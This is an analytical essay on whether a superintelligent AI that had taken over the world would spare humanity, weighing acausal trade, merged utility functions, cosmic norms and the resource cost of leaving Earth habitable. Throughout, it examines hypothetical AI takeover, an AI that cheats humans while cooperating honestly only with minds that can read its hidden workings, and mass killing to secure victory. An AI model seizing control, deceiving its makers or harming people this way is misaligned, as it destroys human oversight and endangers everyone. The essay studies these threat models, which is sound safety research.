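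In the Center on Long-Term Risk's post, Lukas Gloor gives another reason why a merger might leave some values out. Each new member brings more help but also divides everyone's attention among more value systems. Working out what an obscure value system recommends takes effort, so Gloor advises people to concentrate on values they know well, and he counts direct acquaintance as an advantage. This would favour humans living under an AI, because hardly any other agent would be as well placed as that AI to know what they wanted. But Gloor also says that with infinite computing power, the most inclusive merger would bring the largest gains. A superintelligent AI would be closer to that ideal than people are, so it would have less need to concentrate on its neighbours.

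Gloor lists many ways in which potential members differ, including how common their values are, how well others understand them and how easy they are to benefit. He worries that these differences will tempt members to adopt rules that suit themselves while believing the rules are impartial. An AI might tell itself that it was ignoring the helpless for the sake of efficiency, when its real reason was that it wasn't helpless. Agents in other circumstances wouldn't have that reason, so the AI couldn't count on them to adopt the same rule, and they might adopt rules that excluded its values. This gives agents with very different amounts of power a good reason for caution, but it does less to restrain AIs that have all conquered their planets and are in similar positions.

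A defeated humanity would be safer relying on members who do have bargaining power and who want people to survive.

### Human values and these particular humans

Suppose members with a tenth of the total weight care about human flourishing. Agents following the merged utility function might still let the people on a conquered Earth die, because they might be able to give those members more of what they want elsewhere.

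A member who wants as many flourishing human lives as possible, and doesn't mind where they are, will want them created wherever that takes the fewest resources. That is probably in worlds ruled by an AI that shares human values, which would already have built its economy around providing what people need. A paperclip-maximizing AI would have to repurpose land and machinery that it had developed for something else. If the merged utility function includes both paperclips and people, the best arrangement may be for each AI to keep making what it already makes.

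In a simple example from Oesterheld, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples rule separate universes, each with 100 tons of steel. If each becomes more efficient the more of one product they make, they do best when the queen makes only paperclips and the king makes only staples, so they gain nothing by merging their goals. If the same were true of paperclips and human lives, the AI on Earth would act exactly as it would without a merger, however much weight human values had in the merged utility function.

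This argument assumes that the thousandth flourishing world is as valuable as the first. Members whose returns diminish separately in each world, as Bob's do, and who want every inhabited world to keep at least some people, would gain a lot for the resources spent on a conquered Earth where the AI would otherwise leave nobody alive.

The argument also fails for members who care about the particular people living on Earth. They won't accept happy strangers in another galaxy as a substitute, so only the AI that controls the Earth can give them what they want. Oesterheld suggests that if opportunities to serve some utility function are rare, the merger should perhaps give it extra attention when one comes up, because otherwise its holders would have little reason to join. By that reasoning, a wish to save these particular people deserves more attention from the AI on Earth than a general wish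 for flourishing.

Members at the other extreme only want humanity to exist somewhere. If humanity survives in some branches, these members already have what they want, so sparing the Earth would add nothing to their utility. Their preference doesn't meet the requirement in Treutlein's proof that preferences break down into separate contributions from each world. Oesterheld mentions biodiversity as another value that may be like this.

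It is hard to say which kinds of concern would be common, but Oesterheld gives some reason to expect general ones. He draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones. On this account, a member in another universe is more likely to care about happiness or fairness than about any individual on Earth. The experiments behind the theory used human subjects, but Oesterheld argues that other intelligent species probably evolved the same two ways of thinking, because planning and social life require both. He has no evidence from any other civilization. If he is right, most of the weight given to human values would do little to help the people on a conquered Earth.

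Members might also misjudge what human values are. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's warning that an AI which had learned every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Oesterheld thinks human values are less fragile than this, and would much prefer such a world to one full of suffering. But the merger could create that world without sparing anyone alive today.

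### How much weight would save the Earth?

These considerations can be combined in a simple test. Divide the members into those who want the people on Earth to survive and those who don't care either way. Let h be the first group's share of the total weight, which leaves 1 − h for the second. Measure each group's utility on a scale where 1 is the worth of a whole universe used exactly as that group would like. On this scale, v is the value that the first group places on the Earth's survival, and c is what the second group loses if the AI leaves the Earth alone. The merged function favours sparing the Earth if

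h × v > (1 − h) × c

which is the same as saying that h must be greater than c/(v + c). Suppose that c is one billionth, so that leaving the Earth alone costs the second group a billionth of everything a universe could give it. The weight required then depends on v as follows.

| Value placed on the Earth's survival (v) | Share of the weight needed (h) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10 million |
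| 0.000001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | one half |
| 10^−20 | all but about 1 part in 100 billion |

A value of 0.01 describes members who would give up 1% of a universe to save the people of one planet. That is reasonable for anyone with diminishing returns, because 99% of a universe is almost as good to them as all of it. A tiny minority of such members would be enough to save the Earth.

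The figure of 10^−20 describes members who value lives linearly. If they think a universe could support 10^30 people, then the roughly 10^10 people on Earth are worth 10^10/10^30, or 10^−20, of what they hope for. Even with a tenth of the total weight, these members would add only 10^−21 to the case for sparing the Earth, compared with 9 × 10^−10 for the case against. So the members who count every life equally would do the least for the people on Earth. The two figures for v differ by a factor of 10^18, and nobody knows which is closer to how much distant civilizations would care.

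The test is too pessimistic in treating everyone in the second group as wanting the same thing. If the AI turns the Earth into paperclips, only the members who like paperclips gain anything. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that this kind of cooperation could be a very effective way to fund moral public goods, which many parties value but each would rather leave others to fund.

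Human survival could be something that many members each value slightly. Suppose 1,000 members with equal weights want different things, but each values the survival of the people on Earth at 10^−11 of a universe. Acting alone, none of them would give up a billionth of a universe for it. But clearing the Earth would give one member a billionth of a universe, while sparing it would give all 1,000 members 10^−11 each, ten times as much in total. An AI maximizing the merged function would therefore spare the Earth, even though no member cared much about it.

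Falling slightly short of the required weight could be disastrous, because maximizing a weighted sum of linear utilities doesn't divide resources in proportion to the weights. In the earlier division of one unit, one party gets everything unless the weights exactly balance. In Oesterheld's example of three people with different tastes in cake, at least one person gets no cake whatever weights they choose, unless two weighted preferences happen to tie. So if humanity had 90% of the weight it needed to keep the Earth, it might get none of the Earth rather than 90% of it.

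The test also uses the 0-to-1 scale that worked out badly for the millionaire. If the members who care about humans have little power, the others will not accept a large h, however many such members there are. Estimating h therefore means estimating how much power these members have across all of reality. Treutlein lists the distribution of values among cooperators as an open question, and asks whether humans can make useful progress on it or will have to leave it to superintelligent AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk published much of the work on this kind of cooperation but does not currently treat the subject as a research priority, according to its *Overview* of that work.

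### Members with other plans for humanity

Some members might prefer that people not survive, or not survive as they are. Oesterheld argues that a merger should count every preference that guides its members' actions, moral or not. He imagines 20 sadists playing a cooperation game in which the prize is time spent torturing someone. Cooperating gets them more torture, just as it would get other players more of what they want.

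The test needs another term to allow for such members. If members with a share g of the weight would each lose d from human survival, then sparing the Earth requires

h × v > (1 − h) × c + g × d

If g × d is larger than h × v, the merged function will favour getting rid of people even when keeping them takes no resources. It also counts every stranger's wish to experiment on you in favour of the experiment. Under a norm of non-interference, such a wish doesn't permit the experiment, however strong it is and however many others share it.

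These members needn't be cruel. One who cares only about preventing suffering might want the AI to alter people so they couldn't feel pain, or to replace them with beings that had never felt it. Oesterheld also imagines an agent who cares mainly about art and interesting lives, and whose world contains a lot of war and loneliness, which are common themes in art. Such an agent would vote to keep humanity alive, but perhaps not to make it comfortable.

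Opposed preferences may cancel out. Oesterheld suggests that when members with roughly equal resources disagree about an issue, none of them should act on it, just as charities for and against gun control could agree to give their money to something else. If the members who wanted humans to survive were evenly matched with those who opposed it, the decision would fall to members who were indifferent to humans, and even a billionth of a universe would be enough for them to decide against humanity.

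Members who wish people well could still harm them by acting on what they think people would want after further reflection. Oesterheld warns that this kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, as when a mother argues that everyone would put her son ahead of all other children if only they spent enough time with him. An AI that wanted the land might similarly argue that people would, if they thought about it properly, agree to be painlessly replaced by something smaller. Oesterheld's remedy is to idealize each agent's values only in ways the agent itself would approve, though he thinks those ways would be very difficult to find out. The remedy also applies only to agents whose values there is a reason to include in the merger. If the people on Earth have no weight of their own, their views about what should happen to them will count only if some member with weight cares about them.

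## What would it cost an AI to spare humanity, and what would each price buy?

The weight test used a billionth of a universe as the amount of resources an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone. Both predictions depend on that figure. An AI that keeps a norm has to give up that amount, while an AI that maximizes a merged utility function has to compare leaving the Earth alone with everything else it could do with the same resources. An AI could also keep people alive with much less than a billionth of a universe, in forms that many of them would hate.

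### A gap in the shell

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap in them to keep the Earth warm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the light lost through that gap at about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output. Figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) give nearly the same fraction, with the Earth intercepting about 2 × 10^17 of the 4 × 10^26 watts the Sun gives off.

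A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, about four millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The rest of that sunlight warms the oceans and keeps everything else alive.

Yudkowsky argues against the view that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. His whole fortune would buy fewer than three billion things at $77 each, and there are far more things than that to buy. People could earn the sunlight by working for the AI only if they could do more with it than the AI could. After cars arrived, many horses were sent to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for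 their hay.

Commenters pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another recalled that in an earlier version of the argument, about Bill Gates, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Gates gives money away but said he does so for purposes of his own. So even if sparing humanity took few of an AI's resources, the AI would still need some reason to do it, and that reason would have to be stronger the more resources it took.

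### Why waiting may cost more than the planet

An AI that wanted to spread beyond the solar system would probably build its first factories on Earth. The fastest way to expand them might boil the oceans or use living things as fuel. Keeping people alive would slow the AI down, and the delay would put some galaxies out of its reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, so every year more galaxies become too distant for anything leaving here, even light, to ever reach them.

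According to Ord, the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the region loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. This amounts to about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* cites these figures correctly.

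A patient AI that valued all matter equally would therefore lose more by starting one second late than by giving humanity the whole solar system forever. This would not hold at the beginning, when the AI would have only the solar system to build with, so using less of its sunlight and metal would cause a delay.

Losing one part in 5 billion a year is still very little. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, says the relative loss is what matters, and at this rate it would take about 50 million years to lose 1%. He argues that human settlers would do well to wait a year if that improved their chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion, and the same reasoning applies to an AI. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI might want to spend time making sure it could control its probes before launching them across the universe. If it built its factories on Mars in the meantime, sparing people might hardly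 delay it at all.

Ord's estimate assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The proportion lost is nearly the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

An AI that waits loses more if other civilizations are expanding towards us, since they will take whatever it doesn't reach first. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest must be at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilizations were any more common, one would already have taken the Earth. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in a hundred million for each year it waits. This bound is rough. If both sides expand at nearly the speed of light, they meet halfway, 50 million light years out, and a year's delay moves that frontier back by half a light year. The loss is one part in a hundred million along a single line, but about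 three parts in a hundred million by volume if rivals are closing in from every side.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. The table converts between delay and resources, using Ord's rate and Matolcsi's bound.

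| | No rivals | Rivals 100 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a month's delay | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 1.2 billion |
| Cost of a year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| Delay that costs a billionth | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| Delay that costs a trillionth | 2 days | less than an hour |

A billionth is thus a generous estimate of what an AI would give up to spare humanity if nobody else is expanding, but it could be too low by a factor of ten or more if rivals are.

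Soares adds that an AI might be tempted to burn Earth's plants and animals for energy to launch its probes sooner. By a figure he recalls but hasn't checked recently, this would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano considers that gain negligible compared with the delay from keeping the planet habitable.

### What the AI could keep

Redwood Research thinks that avoiding catastrophic damage to the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in shelters while the AI wrecked the planet around them would require fewer resources. Keeping them only as uploads, which are working copies of their minds run on a computer, would require fewer still, possibly about a trillionth or even less. These are guesses from what Redwood Research calls low-effort notes, and the order is more reliable than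 the numbers. The last two rows of the table add forms of survival that other writers have suggested.

| What the AI keeps | Rough cost | Life it allows | Would it satisfy a non-interference norm? | Would it satisfy a payer who wants these people alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Probably under a billionth | People stay where they are | Yes, if the AI also leaves them alone | Yes |
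| People in shelters | Less than a habitable Earth | Bodily life that depends on the AI for everything | Only if they freely agreed to move | Probably, if conditions are decent |
| Running uploads | About a trillionth | Life in a simulated world | Only for volunteers | Only if the payer thinks an upload is the same person |
| Stored brain scans | Probably little less than uploads | None unless somebody runs them | Only for volunteers | Not while they stay in storage |
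| Genetic data and archives | Less again | None for anyone now living | No | No |

On a habitable Earth, people could go on farming, having children and arguing about politics much as before, though they would have no say in what the AI did elsewhere. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post about this kind of future, argues that life could be very good within whatever resources the AI set aside, because a superintelligence could run things well with little effort. But people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AI's, and in the very distant future their small store of matter and energy would limit how long they could last.

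A shelter could be anything from a comfortable domed town to a bunk and a ration. Either way, people would lose their homes and every wild place on Earth. A trading partner might accept this if it wanted them to stay alive, but might not if it wanted them to stay free.

Whether an upload counts as survival is partly a philosophical question. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern of memories and dispositions may be content to continue on a computer, while someone who thinks her life ends with her brain will regard the upload as a different person with her memories. Redwood Research lets each person decide, counting an upload as a death unless the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection.

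Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains in case some other civilization wanted them. A stored scan has no experiences, and if nobody ever runs it, the person is as dead as if the AI had kept nothing. Storing the scans without running them may not save the AI many resources either. It would still have to scan eight billion brains before its factories killed everyone, and the computing power to run them would be trivial for an AI with galaxies to draw on.

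The last row comes from a comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. A sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data. AIs pretending to be human would raise the first generation, and internet archives would help restore the culture. This would satisfy someone who wanted human beings to exist, but it wouldn't help the people who had died.

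Soares adds another kind of substitute, which he counts as killing us. An AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved version of them, much as people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals didn't suffer.

### When a tiny price is still too high

Sparing humanity may take too much from an impatient AI, even if it takes only a trillionth of what the AI wants. Redwood Research considers AIs that would lose more than a millionth of what they want if they were delayed by a month. An AI would meet that threshold if it valued each year just 0.0012% less than the year before. At 5% a year, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it wants in a month's delay, or four million times what it would supposedly give up by sparing the Earth. But an AI that impatient has less to gain from taking over the world, since much of the reward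 would come late, and people might be able to strike a deal with it beforehand.

Even a patient AI would have to hurry if it were racing others. If two AIs each doubled their industry every week and one paused for four weeks to move people into shelters, it would end up with a sixteenth of its rival's industry and might lose everything. Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' lead can win one side a much larger share even though it adds almost nothing to the total. Soares expects less conflict because he thinks a single AI could pull decisively ahead before a long fight began. If the competing AIs maximized the same merged utility function, they would have no reason to race. A shared norm could also help if each AI trusted the others to keep it, because then none would fall behind by sparing people.

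Killing people may improve an AI's chances of winning. If mass killing raised those chances by one percentage point, the AI's expected gain would be a hundredth of everything it wanted, ten million times more than it would lose by sparing the Earth. A weaker AI is more likely to need such methods, though Redwood Research notes that an AI might also spare people to keep human allies during the transition. These deaths would happen before humanity is defeated, so they would reduce the number of people left to spare.

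Humans could remain a danger to the AI after its takeover. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, and that taking those people apart is easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. A commenter added that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using few resources compared with those needed to keep that human alive.

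An AI might also have a slight wish to spare people but never act on it. People and organizations hardly ever act on extremely small aims unrelated to what they are already doing, because attending to them takes too much effort. Redwood Research thinks an AI rebuilding whole planets would be better able to act on such aims, and considers it plausible but unlikely that the AI would fail to do so. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

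How the AI thinks about small shares also matters. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies. An AI that set aside a fixed fraction of its resources for minor concerns could easily spare the Earth. But if it chose directly between the Earth's people and 20 more galaxies of paperclips, a mild fondness for people wouldn't be enough to save them.

### What each prediction would buy

A norm that requires consent rules out most of the ways an AI could spare humanity using few resources. The AI could not scan people's brains or move them to shelters against their will. Suppose it announces that the oceans will boil next month and offers everyone a place underground. Most people would accept, but that would not mean they consented to the boiling. Whether the AI had broken the norm would depend on whether the norm covers people's homes as well as their bodies.

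The norm could also require the AI to preserve the whole planet for a few people. Suppose that all but a thousand people happily choose to become uploads. If the thousand have a right to stay on a habitable Earth, the AI still faces almost the full delay from preserving the planet, because that delay comes from protecting the oceans and the air and depends very little on how many people stay. A norm that accepted the consent people would give on reflection would be less demanding, since the AI could decide that the thousand would eventually agree to uploading.

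Not everyone who expects AIs to respect boundaries expects them to preserve the Earth. One commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture are likely to develop such respect, which would lead them to leave humans alone because humans are already here. But the commenter allows that humanity might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence. People who hadn't chosen to live there could reasonably say that the AI had not left them alone.

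A merged utility function favours the option that uses the fewest resources while satisfying the members who hold weight in it. The outcome depends on how much more those members value one form of human survival than the next least resource-intensive one. Suppose they would give up 1% of a universe to keep people on a habitable Earth and 0.9% to keep them as uploads. Keeping the Earth is then worth an extra 0.1% of a universe to them and takes about a billionth of a universe more from the other members, so a weight of around one in a million is enough to secure it. If they value uploads just as much, no amount of weight will save the Earth, because they gain nothing from using the extra resources.

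Matolcsi proposes that humans who keep control of their own world reward AIs that spare people. He would offer 10 planets to an AI that left people alone, with deductions for anyone killed during the takeover. He would offer 2 if the AI killed everyone's bodies but ran their uploads, provided he was assured that the uploads had experiences like ours. But an AI that cared about distant galaxies would lose more than the extra 8 planets from a single second of delay, so it would choose the uploads. Matolcsi acknowledges this and says the payment should exceed whatever the AI expects to lose by waiting.

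Under a merged utility function, members with too little weight to save the Earth might still have enough to save uploads, which need about a thousandth as much. The merged function would also rank the lesser forms of survival, while a non-interference norm would give no guidance on which of them to provide if an AI found that following the norm took too many resources. People who had lost the Earth might then wake up in a simulated world under the merged function, whether or not they had agreed to it.

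## Why would an AI that has already won respect a norm that humans cannot enforce?

One reader of Critch's post asked why cosmic society would gain anything from treating humans well, since they can contribute almost nothing to it. Aliens might as well visit Earth without asking. The objection is stronger against an AI that is already here and has won. Leaving people alone may require the AI to give up only a billionth of what it wants, but it still needs a reason to do so.

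People often keep rules that nobody enforces, out of a sense of honour. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation helps people in the long run, but a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep only the promises that affect one's reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would produce the same shortcut. They add that human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European settlers broke their treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

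Cooperation can also survive because the parties will meet again. But *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, which models how strategies evolve in two repeated games, finds that cooperation declines as power becomes more unequal. A defeated humanity can neither repay the AI nor retaliate, so any selfish reason for the AI to follow the norm has to come from someone else.

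### The rock marked "cooperate"

Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* in 2022 to correct the idea that agents following logical decision theories are friendly to everyone. He starts by changing Newcomb's problem. Normally, a predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in another, and these agents leave it. In Soares's version, the million is there whatever the agent does, so they take both boxes, because they give something up only when someone else's choice depends on whether they do.

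That is why they defect against the rock marked "cooperate", which cooperates with everyone. Soares thinks humans who build an AI they don't understand are like the rock. They would have switched on a treacherous AI just as readily, so the AI gains nothing by being loyal.

The AI could exploit humans and still cooperate with its equals. Soares imagines an AI that cooperates only with minds able to find a password hidden in its workings. An alien superintelligence that found the password by reading the AI's code would be treated honestly, while humans would miss it and be cheated. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else.

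Soares describes a case in which an agent would cooperate with a rock because exploiting it would earn less overall. Suppose 10% of the players an agent meets are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with both them and a rock. With the payoffs from the dilemma between twins, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets $1,000,000 each time. An agent that exploits rocks gets $1,001,000 from a tenth of its games and $1,000 from the rest, or $101,000 on average.

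Far fewer than 90% of the players need to be punishers. An agent gains only $1,000 by exploiting a rock, but loses $999,000 each time a punisher refuses to cooperate with it. If a tenth of the players are rocks and most of the others don't care how anyone treats rocks, one punisher in every 9,000 players is enough to make sparing the rocks worthwhile.

Soares asks for a majority of punishers, counted by wealth, because the prize in his example is half of the universe within the AI's reach. The first commenter on the post objected that this answers the wrong question. The commenter accepted Soares's argument about large shares of the universe, but the dispute was about whether an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the humans who already exist. A general condition covers both cases. The AI does better to spare humanity if

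p × L > c

where c is the share of everything it wants that it gives up by sparing people, and L is the share it would lose if punished. p is the chance that harming people would bring that punishment, minus the chance that sparing them would bring an equal one. If c is one half, no punishment can be enough unless it takes more than half of everything the AI wants. The table shows what is enough if c is a billionth.

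| What punishment would take from the AI (L) | Chance needed (p) |
|---|---|
| Everything it wants | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| A millionth | 1 in 1,000 |
| A billionth | Certainty |

### Would distant civilizations refuse to trade?

If the members of Critch's acausal society refused to trade with AIs that harm the weak, those AIs would lose whatever they had hoped to gain from trade.

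One reason potential partners might join an embargo against an AI that cheats humans is that they fear being cheated too. They may also be unable to fully understand the hidden machinery that lets it cheat. Soares doesn't know how much concealment would be worthwhile for the AI, because more of it would let the AI exploit more victims but scare off more partners. However, the partners with the most to offer are probably the ones best able to read its mind, so they could trade with it safely even if it cheats others.

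A civilization that can tell today whether the AI is cheating may not be able to in a million years, if the AI improves faster than the civilization does. Such a civilization therefore has a selfish reason to prefer partners who don't cheat those unable to check. This applies to civilizations that will deal with the AI repeatedly, and much less to a single exchange between universes.

The other reason to respect the norm is principle, but Soares doubts that many civilizations would act on it. He sees no particular virtue in cooperating with a rock. He says the way to avoid exploitation is to stop being a rock, rather than hope that the universe is full of beings who punish exploitation.

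An embargo also hurts those who impose it, since they give up trades that would benefit them. Soares defines a threat as a commitment to do something that harms both oneself and another party, made to change what that party does. Like Treutlein, he expects rational agents to ignore threats, because giving in invites more of them. If he is right, an AI would ignore an embargo whose only purpose was to change its behaviour, but it would have to take seriously a refusal by partners who really thought the trade was bad.

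The AI would also have to care what civilizations beyond its reach decide, and think that its own choices bear on their decisions. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives reasons to doubt that AIs will generally reason this way. A causal decision theorist who foresees a situation where acausal reasoning would do better can commit to the better policy beforehand, so competition needn't favour agents who reason acausally. Some learning algorithms also appear to favour causal behaviour. Two AIs that share a decision theory may still have different evidence or model the same problem differently, which weakens the link between their choices.

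An AI that considered only the physical effects of its actions would have no reason to care about an embargo in another universe, but it could still fear someone who might one day arrive in its own.

### An older brother

Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, turns this fear into an argument for sparing weaker species. An AI wakes up near the centre of the galaxy more than two billion years ago. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so the AI is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and an older one could easily destroy it. It models the oldest superintelligence in order to negotiate a surrender, and finds that this older brother is frightened too, because it woke up with the same evidence and also concluded that something older was probably out there.

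In the story, neither AI can be sure that it is the strongest, so they agree that the stronger will protect the weaker one's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. Some pairs of AIs do this by merging their utility functions. Others follow a norm of non-interference, and the stronger AI leaves the weaker one alone in its own star system.

The older brother then asks the younger AI to spare species that would go on to build a superintelligence, because it could never have existed if someone had wiped out its own creators first. It vows to destroy any superintelligence that hasn't committed to this, and the younger AI agrees to leave such species completely undisturbed. In the story, this is why humans have never seen any sign of aliens.

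The bargain protects humans from alien AIs much better than from their own. It protects a species because that species may later build a superintelligence that could take revenge. A defeated humanity has already built one, and that AI no longer needs its makers. People could regain this protection only if they might build another, which the AI would want to prevent.

The same difficulty affects Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking April Fools' Day essay. It imagines a pact among superintelligences across many universes and suggests that they would look after weaker species, partly because those species might one day create a member that was fond of them. A species whose creation has turned on it can't count on having created such a member. The essay also concedes that the pact has no direct power in universes that none of its members control.

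A broader version of the argument doesn't depend on what the weak may become. *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* proposes that every agent should treat weaker agents well because it may someday meet a stronger one. If stronger agents spare those who spared others, sparing the weak today protects the AI later. The post calls this vertical reciprocity.

The value of this insurance depends on what the stronger power gives in return. Suppose the AI leaves a billionth of its resources to humans, and the stronger power leaves a billionth of its own to the AI. If the two have similar resources, the AI gives up a billionth for certain and has only a chance of getting a billionth back, so an AI that values resources linearly would refuse. It would accept if the stronger power had a thousand times as many resources and the AI had more than a one in a thousand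 chance of meeting it.

Non-interference is a better deal for the AI than merging utility functions, because each party keeps whatever is inside its own boundary. Humans have one planet, while the AI may have galaxies. By leaving people their planet, the AI helps uphold a norm that could protect everything it owns.

A commenter on the older brother story thought the bargain assumed diminishing returns. An AI that valued paperclips linearly would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them to a guaranteed half. This is a serious problem for bargains in which AIs divide territory, but it matters less when the AI is giving up only a billionth.

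### What if nobody stronger is out there?

A commenter on the post about vertical reciprocity replied with a fable in which the post's author warns lions that dragons might punish them for eating gazelles. The lions look around, see an empty universe and keep eating. Some may believe in dragons, but the others eat better and have more offspring. The author replied that an AI built on Earth is unlikely to be the first in a universe about 13.8 billion years old, and that a single stronger enemy could destroy it.

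The author admits that if intelligent life is very rare, an AI could be justified in ignoring the scheme, since the expansion of space limits whom it can ever meet. Whether anyone else is nearby also affects how much the AI gives up by sparing people. By the earlier estimates, a month's delay loses the AI about 50 times as much if rivals are expanding towards us from 100 million light years away. But those rivals might be stronger than the AI, so it would also have more reason to accept that loss.

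Another commenter raised a deeper problem, which they couldn't see how to resolve. An AI that knew it was the strongest in the universe would have no use for insurance. The next strongest could work this out and would expect nothing from the one above it, and so on down the ranking. Cooperation failed in the same way in Oesterheld's line of people once they knew their places. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* similarly thought that agents would become less interested in cooperating as they grew more powerful, and that uncertainty about their rank would only partly make up for this.

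The chain therefore requires that the agent at the top not know it is at the top. The oldest AI in the story doesn't know this, because it started with the same evidence as all the others. The chain doesn't require every agent to have a superior, which would be impossible if there were finitely many agents.

However, Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that some selfish reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilization might no longer have. An AI might spare people for a million years while it explored, then find that it had nothing to fear.

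But the AI would also have less to gain by removing people once it had launched its probes. Most of the billionth comes from the delay before launch, and after that people take up only a single planet. Soares estimates that being confident enough to claim one star system would take about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which means a doubt of roughly one in 10^22. He thinks a superintelligence could be that confident about what a particular human had failed to notice, since it could scan her brain. It couldn't scan beings it had never found, so ruling them out that completely would be much harder.

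### The cosmic host

Bostrom's draft is mainly about what humans should do when they build superintelligence, but it also describes how distant powers could influence an AI. He uses "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in so many different ways.

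The host may care what happens in places it can't reach, and it can influence them through acausal trade. For instance, it could make a few paperclips in its own region if it expects a paperclip-maximizing AI on Earth to follow its norms, and none otherwise. The AI might also come within the host's reach later, by meeting one of the host's members as both expand.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be better than humans at discovering cosmic norms and seeing the reasons to follow them. He expects it to comply to the extent that those reasons are selfish, but where they are moral, it would also have to care about morality. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it, but an AI that wants only paperclips would close it.

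*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply from March 2026, objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. The objection applies equally to the older brother's argument, which works only if young AIs everywhere reach the same conclusion.

Even if a host exists and enforces its norms, those norms may do little for defeated humans. Bostrom says they might reflect the preferences of the host's members, weighted by power. He suggests that the host might care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about what its goals are. An AI that treated its makers terribly could still cooperate well with other superintelligences. And if alignment failures everywhere tended to produce AIs with the same goal, a host made up mostly of such AIs might welcome another.

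### Tests of kindness

An AI that had ruled out any stronger power in its own universe could still wonder whether that universe was a test. Soares gives this possibility little weight. He expects an AI to recognize reality by its computing resources, which would exceed any simulation's, and by problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Even if the AI were in a simulation, those running it might reward something other than respecting the norm, such as the AI's success at its own goals or filling the universe with molecular corkscrews.

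*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post from 2025, tries to get around the first of these problems. The testers simulate a world and edit the minds in it, so that its inhabitants can never think certain truths about mathematics and logic, and falsehoods appear to work. Suppose the rulers of a simulated world are old women who have mastered magic. Whenever they reason from first principles, the edits convince them that magic must exist. If one of them notices an inconsistency, the testers rewind her thoughts and make sure she misses it next time.

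The women believe that nobody could ever challenge them, and the testers watch how they treat the weak. If they torture anyone, actors take the victims' places. After a few years the testers reveal themselves. Merciful rulers then receive a large share of resources in the outside world, while cruel ones become ordinary citizens with no reward.

The testers avoid harsh punishment because they might be in a test themselves. Their restraint also makes the scheme less like a threat, since a cruel ruler ends up no worse off than if she had never been tested. An AI that refuses to give in to threats could still accept a reward.

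In a comment, the post's author argues that even a remote possibility of such a test would be enough to make the AI spend 0.0000001% of the universe on being kind to humans. That is one billionth of the universe, the same as the figure for sparing the Earth. The post doesn't claim that an AI would consider the test likely.

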